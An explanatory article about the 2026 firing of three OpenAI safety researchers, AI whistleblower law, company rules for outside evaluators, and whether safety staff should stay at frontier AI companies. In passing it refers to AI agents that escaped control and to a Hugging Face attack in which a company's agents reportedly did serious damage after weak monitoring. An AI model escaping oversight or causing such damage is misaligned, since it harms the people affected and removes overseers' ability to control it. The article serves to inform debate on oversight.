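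After The Information reported on September 1 that the model Astra revealed less of its thinking, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of these chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

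OpenAI gave each of the researchers a different reason for the firing. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or when. A guard took his badge and walked him out. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.

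Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work, and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it didn't. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody what was in it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it must have objected to something else, which it hasn't named.

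OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

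Outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a common policy and can also protect the people dismissed. But privacy doesn't explain why, as the researchers say, it gave them nothing in writing either. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't. (A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write down as little as possible, whether or not it did anything wrong.)

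Both accounts could also be partly true. Someone can break a rule about sensitive information and also be someone the company is glad to have a reason to fire. To tell whether the researchers' views mattered, we would need to know how OpenAI treated a quieter employee who had done the same things, but no such comparison is public. Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. If other people questioned in the inquiry also used them and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

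Balesni is not certain of the motive. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he first wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He later said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### The researchers' letter and what followed

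On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and three oversight bodies, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

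OpenAI's research leaders replied that they "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thought OpenAI would have to make some sacrifice to show that working with outsiders doesn't harm a researcher's career. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

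The three also warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Korbak later said that former colleagues had told them they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public. Mowshowitz noted that current staff had not commented.

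On October 29, twenty House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". This is broader than the legal meaning of the term, since the researchers describe internal dissent and authorised contact. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the lawmakers asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of November 13.

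The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the company had a chance to act on the employees' warning before its agents did serious damage.

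### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on the team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had received a warning after sharing it with board members. He said the supposed leak was a separate document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive information before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about when the company expected such AI to arrive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

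If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he got into trouble, like Balesni two years later, over a document he believed contained no secrets. But he says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and might have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024) observed that Aschenbrenner was one of four safety-minded people who had left OpenAI by that May and did not appear to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Nearly all of the company's staff had signed it. People who distrusted Altman were presumably less likely both to sign and to stay, so OpenAI need not have pushed any of the four out for not signing.

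In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that colleagues notice this. Several disputed dismissals are more suspicious than one, but they don't show that any particular one was retaliation, because a company with thousands of employees will sometimes have legitimate reasons to dismiss people who have also complained.

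OpenAI's exit agreement also used to include a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in 2024, refused although he had nearly $2 million at stake. When the terms became public that May, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the condition on vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

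In this case outside pressure clearly changed company policy, though it took someone willing to risk a fortune. A ban on criticism is harder to defend than a duty of confidentiality, because it can forbid former employees from repeating criticism based entirely on public facts.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VentureBeat, eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had previously worked there. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers involved nothing illegal.

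The signers asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not ban criticism about risk, and would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would also let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk after all other channels had failed. The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

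Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signers would presumably blame confidentiality agreements. Outsiders can't tell whether someone bound by such an agreement is withholding a serious fact or has none.

### What the law protects

In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so OpenAI didn't have to prove anything before firing the three. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids some reasons for dismissal at companies that train the largest models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

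The strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers would probably qualify, but recruiters and chip engineers probably wouldn't.

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or a model escaping control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the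 company broke a law, which fills part of the gap that the Right to Warn signers complained about.

The employee may also report a violation of the law's transparency rules, which require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If such a company skips a test it promised in its framework, a safety researcher can report a breach of state law. Before 2026, skipping the test would often not have been illegal. Other employees can report such a breach too, under an older California law that protects people who report illegal acts.

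SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the public.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for an early court order. The judge must consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from speaking up. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is much stricter than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the court thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, the company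 would meet the usual standard but probably fail under SB 53.

If Korbak and Balesni sued, this rule could force OpenAI to explain itself in detail. They had investigated agents that escaped control, so they were probably covered employees, and both had raised concerns internally. But they would first have to convince a court that they had reported a specific and substantial danger. A warning that AI companies may gradually lose the ability to read their models' reasoning might be too general.

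Luskin (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, thought the law fell short overall but praised it for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights. The law may not last. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, a bill pending in the House of Representatives would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

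The European Union protects more kinds of people. Since August 2, 2026, its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous online channel for reports about developers of general-purpose models.

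Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. They must usually have reported to an authority first and had no adequate response within three months, or in some cases six, but they can skip this step if the public is in imminent danger. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, a court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise. Each member state sets its own remedies, which must include full compensation. However, the report has to concern a breach of the law, while in California a danger can be enough. The directive would also help a researcher in Dublin or Paris much more than one in San Francisco.

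The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. They could report to federal officials, Congress or someone in authority at the company. Remedies would include reinstatement, back pay and damages.

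Until Congress passes something like it, researchers at listed companies can sometimes rely on financial law. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees of such companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Act would protect a researcher who reported a belief that the company had lied to investors about a failed safety test, but not one who believed it had honestly disclosed a terrible risk.

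### Three cases

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco asks in a company-wide chat channel why a model is launching before anyone has finished testing whether it can escape control. If the company's safety framework promises that test, the researcher is pointing out a likely violation of SB 53. The law protects reports to people with authority to act, so a channel with thousands of members is an awkward place to raise the issue, and the researcher would be safer also sending the question and the evidence to a manager. A vaguer question, such as "Are we sure this is safe?", discloses nothing and would probably get no protection. Several colleagues who complained together about their own working conditions might have some protection under labour law. The company is more likely to regard the researcher as difficult than to dismiss them over one question.

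Now suppose the researcher writes a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, removes the company's secrets and sends it to a researcher at a nonprofit. SB 53 doesn't cover this, because the recipient is neither a public authority nor someone with authority inside the company. If the document contains no secrets, the company has no good claim that the researcher stole any, but it may still be able to dismiss the researcher. The best protection is written permission that names the document, the recipient and the channel. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal, and the company still objected to his contact with outsiders. Having a colleague check the edited version would also help, since Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagreed about whether one line was sensitive.

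Finally, suppose the researcher has test results suggesting that a model now in use could help people make a biological weapon, and takes them to California's attorney general. The legislature wrote SB 53 for this case. The company may not punish the researcher for the report, and no employment contract can forbid it. The report is exempt from public records requests, though the attorney general may pass it to the governor or the federal government. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer when reporting a suspected violation of the law. Delaware's attorney general also supervises OpenAI, but SB 53 doesn't name that office, so the researcher should ask a lawyer before reporting to it instead.

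Even in the last case, where the law protects the researcher, the company could find another reason to dismiss them, and the resulting lawsuit might take years.

### Rules inside companies

A company can give staff who raise concerns more protection than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, so job candidates and outsiders can read what the company has promised. In the same month, Anthropic updated its safety framework to include an anonymous way for staff to report breaches, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns.

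SB 53 has since required the largest developers to provide anonymous reporting channels. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. Such a channel would have helped at OpenAI in early 2024. Transformer noted a Washington Post report from that time that an investigation into Altman's dismissal had given employees no confidential way to share what they knew with the investigators.

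Anonymity has limits, though. If only four people have seen a test result, management can probably guess who reported it.

Companies also need clear rules for talking to outside assessors, and Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR is the most detailed public example. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

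An employee who answers METR's questions about a failed safety test therefore knows the company has approved the conversation and knows which subjects to avoid. Korbak's job at OpenAI was to talk to METR, but he says nobody has explained what he did wrong. A usable rule would also specify which messaging apps staff may use, who can approve an exception, and what happens when someone reports their own honest mistake.

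METR decides what it publishes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies still choose who evaluates them.

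In October 2026, METR proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff privately. METR says it had already interviewed key Anthropic employees for an earlier review. Wang fears that employees will be too scared to tell auditors what is really going on. Private interviews could help if METR reports what it learns without making the source obvious, which will be hard when only one person ran a given test.

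## Whether to stay or leave

People who think frontier AI companies are doing something dangerous disagree about whether to work for them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells safety-concerned staff to quit. Her *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) calls people who think they will influence these companies from inside "deluded". Buck Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) summarizes its answer as "it's complicated", recommends some jobs at these companies and warns against most of the others.

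### The case for staying

The simplest argument for staying, that the company will fill the job anyway, is weak according to 80,000 Hours. Companies try to hire the best candidate, so a replacement would probably do the work a little worse, which is an improvement if the work is harmful. Someone who believes a job is harmful also has a common-sense moral reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

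The argument that a researcher's leaving would make no difference is also hard to reconcile with the case for staff leverage. Researchers can't consistently believe it while warning their boss that the company would struggle without them.

A better argument is that the replacement would care less about safety. This is plausible for an engineer who trains models, since someone with the same fears might not take the job, but less plausible for a safety researcher, because people with those fears compete for safety posts. When a reader asked Elmore what would happen if concerned staff left en masse, she answered that almost nothing would change at the companies. Another reader found it odd that companies would pay so much for people who weren't helping. A third replied that these staff might be helping to make money without making anything safer.

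Insiders also have access that outsiders lack, including stronger models, more computing power and colleagues who know how the systems work. Some jobs hardly exist outside these companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), for example, explains that he left a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Insiders may also be the first to see a danger, and they can report it.

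The most sensitive information tends to go to senior people, so a new engineer may know little more than a well-informed outsider. A whistleblower probably gets only one chance, because the company can keep them away from sensitive work afterwards. This gives them a reason to wait for clearer evidence, but they may wait too long.

The last argument, from Hirschman, is that when the most worried people leave, those who remain are less cautious. Shlegeris thinks one more concerned employee makes the most difference where there are only a few, and he exempts Anthropic from his advice because many people there would try to put sensible safety measures in place anyway. On this view, someone at a careless company has more reason to stay than someone at a careful one. But concerned staff at a careless company also get the least support and face the most pressure to change their minds.

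### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter on October 8, 2026 to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he says he isn't judging those who stay. He grants "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

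Safety research has helped companies sell models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many researchers regard as an alignment technique, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that the technique has helped people control models and has arguably sped up the whole field, since models are more useful when they do what people want. It guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though experts disagree sharply about which research does. Leaving a company doesn't avoid the problem, because companies can use techniques that outsiders publish.

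Safety staff may also make their employer look more responsible than it is. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a reputation for safety may help with hiring. A respected safety researcher could therefore help a company recruit the engineers who build its next model.

That depends on what the researcher says in public. Researchers who say publicly that their employer's product could kill everyone do little to promote the company. Elmore complains that most don't say so, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to be hired or defer to friends at the companies. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who called her advice overstated and probably harmful, replied that people who want jobs in AI policy face more pressure to stay quiet. He added that experience at a frontier company gives people a better platform for discussing the danger.

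Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR because he thought he could do more from outside. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes how former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win. He thinks the political will for this won't appear while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and an employee can't give them an independent view.

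But an evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show it, and METR still needs people inside the company to answer its questions, so Benton's plan works better if some of his former colleagues stay.

Bengio is recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave their current employers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. That is tiny compared with what Anthropic has committed to spend, but LawZero could still find a method that the larger companies later adopt.

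### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher's work on a company's safety team reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 10 in a million each year, but also helps the company build and sell more capable models, which increases the chance by 5 in a million. If she leaves, her replacement will do less good and slightly less harm, and her own work at a nonprofit will reduce the chance by 3 in a million each year.

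| | She stays | She leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work at the company | 10 | 4 |
| Contribution to capabilities | −5 | −4 |
| Her work at a nonprofit | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** |

She should stay. But if many capable, worried people want her job, her replacement might earn 7 points instead of 4. Leaving would then be worth 6, so she should go. She should also go if her own work contributes more to capabilities than she thought and subtracts 8 points instead of 5, because staying would then be worth only 2.

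The answer is most sensitive to the estimate of her influence. Leaving is better if her safety work is worth less than 8 points, which would be the case if she has overestimated it by a little more than a quarter. Each of the other figures would have to be wrong by at least 40% to change the answer.

The calculation is very different for someone who trains the models. Suppose such a researcher does 1 point of good by arguing for caution and 20 points of harm by making models more capable, while a replacement would do no good and 18 points of harm. Staying then totals −19 and leaving −18, so leaving is slightly better even if the researcher never works again. If the company took a year to find the replacement, leaving would look far better.

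### How an employee's judgement shifts

A safety researcher is badly placed to estimate her own influence, because a high estimate lets her keep a job she likes. Elmore goes further and claims that influence runs entirely from the company to the employee, which is too strong, since Anthropic's safety staff got extra time to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cotton-Barratt also said that the idea that employees are inevitably corrupted didn't match his impression. But Jason, a commenter, pointed out that almost everyone probably believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

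Bengio says this happened to him. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion one needs. He wanted to protect work he loved, so the bias can arise without a large salary.

A large salary makes it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of their pay. It is also hard to conclude that a project is wrong when everyone around you is working on it, and 80,000 Hours warns against having only friends whose incomes depend on the company's success.

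Fatalism is another factor. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, says many colleagues agreed with him about the risks. But they had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was focus on making their own work as safe as possible.

Employees who are fatalistic about AI may be as afraid of it as ever. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff usually own more stock, so if money simply dulled people's fear, you would expect them to be less concerned. Self-interest may instead affect what people conclude from the danger, for example that nobody can stop the race and so their own company had better win it. That conclusion could still be correct, even though it suits them.

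Experiments on bargaining show that it takes little to bias people's judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of participants the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle.

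When participants learned their roles before reading the papers, plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than defendants' on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Everyone had the same evidence, but those who already knew their role apparently read it differently. The participants were students with little at stake, and only for an afternoon. An AI researcher may have millions of dollars at stake for years, but may also have more expertise and more reason to care about being right.

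### Defences against capture

Jason suggested several defences for people who join anyway. They could live well below their salary, keep enough of their social life outside the company, and find a way to check whether their views are drifting. They could also publicly name their red lines, along with yellow lines that would make them seriously reconsider. Nobody seems to have tested any of this at an AI company, but the bargaining experiments offer some guidance.

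One suggestion is that employees write down their red lines before accepting the job, when they have less to lose by drawing them strictly. They will still have to decide later whether the company has crossed one, and by then they will have a stake in the answer, which is another reason to make the lines precise.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much. In a follow-up study, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found that participants who had read about it expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. But when participants listed the weaknesses in their own case, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. An employee could try the same by writing down, twice a year, the best case that their job does more harm than good.

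Outside advisers can help, but few are neutral. Before resigning, Coxon consulted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar fears and told him quitting was the right decision, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. 80,000 Hours urges people to keep in close contact with others who worry about AI, and discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. These connections don't make the advice wrong, but an employee might do well to ask two people who are likely to disagree, and to show both of them the red lines.

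Employees with enough savings to pay the rent after resigning may still find it painful to give up shares worth many times those savings, so financial independence probably works best for people who decide early how much money is enough. Employees should also watch for changes in their job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

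### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, so he helped build the capabilities he came to fear, unlike most of the prominent researchers who have left with public warnings. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he reportedly thought was more open about safety. He told TIME that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because it had more leaks.

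He saw that progress was speeding up, most obviously in mathematics, and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that it wasn't under control, but no single discovery made him leave. He took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but Mint quotes him as saying that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". The public record doesn't show what he asked his bosses to do or how they answered.

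An Anthropic researcher announced his resignation on X on September 8. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

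Coxon revealed no wrongdoing. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also said he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI.

He addressed the end of his thread to people who were staying. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

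Several answered Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any person). Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026). Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. Benton, by then a former employee, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

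Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's similar post in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the American public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He adds that people repeat what they see others repeating, so the larger audience doesn't show that Coxon was more credible than those who warned before him.

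Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In October Coxon testified to New York's city council. But Fortune (2026) complained of another doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon did ask, at minimum, that leading companies agree not to accelerate the use of powerful internal models to develop their successors.

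In November he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them because he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people mocked him, he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations. He had given up his unvested shares more readily. This suggests that people who fear a technology can still want to profit from it, but it has no bearing on whether his warning was right.

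### When a departure helps those who stay

Coxon's exit in September 2026 gave his colleagues an occasion to speak out, although Hirschman had feared that exit would weaken voice. Their support also strengthened his warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that the warning became vastly more explosive once Hubinger backed it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport, a critic from outside the industry, found the replies from inside Anthropic more shocking than the resignation. A former employee's warning is much harder to dismiss as disgruntlement when people who still work at the company agree with it.

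Several things made this easier than usual. Coxon's main claim was about what people at the companies believed, so colleagues could confirm it without revealing a secret. Those who did were senior, and their chief executive held a similar view and called for a slower pace four days later. A junior engineer at a company whose leaders dismissed the danger would have taken a much greater risk by writing the same words.

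It also mattered that Coxon wasn't on a safety team, because safety staff gained a public ally without losing a colleague. Leike's 2024 post was just as blunt, but his departure left his colleagues without a senior advocate, and OpenAI then disbanded their team.

In their statements, Hubinger and Marks told the public something that a resignation alone could not. A sceptic could still say they only showed how comfortably someone can predict a catastrophe and go back to work. Neither man publicly named anything that would make him leave, so Anthropic had no new reason to fear losing them.

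Most departures are much quieter. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough, and he says most haven't criticised those companies directly. They mainly found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Benton's exit was also fairly quiet at first. He announced it and meant to explain himself at some point, but he says Coxon's resignation two weeks later made him want to say more immediately.

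Leaving quietly keeps relations friendly, which helps someone who will later need the company's cooperation, and it carries less legal risk. But managers can attribute a silent departure to pay or tiredness, and colleagues who share the concern can't cite it. Someone who doesn't want publicity can still send managers and close colleagues a written explanation before leaving, so that those who stay have something specific to raise.
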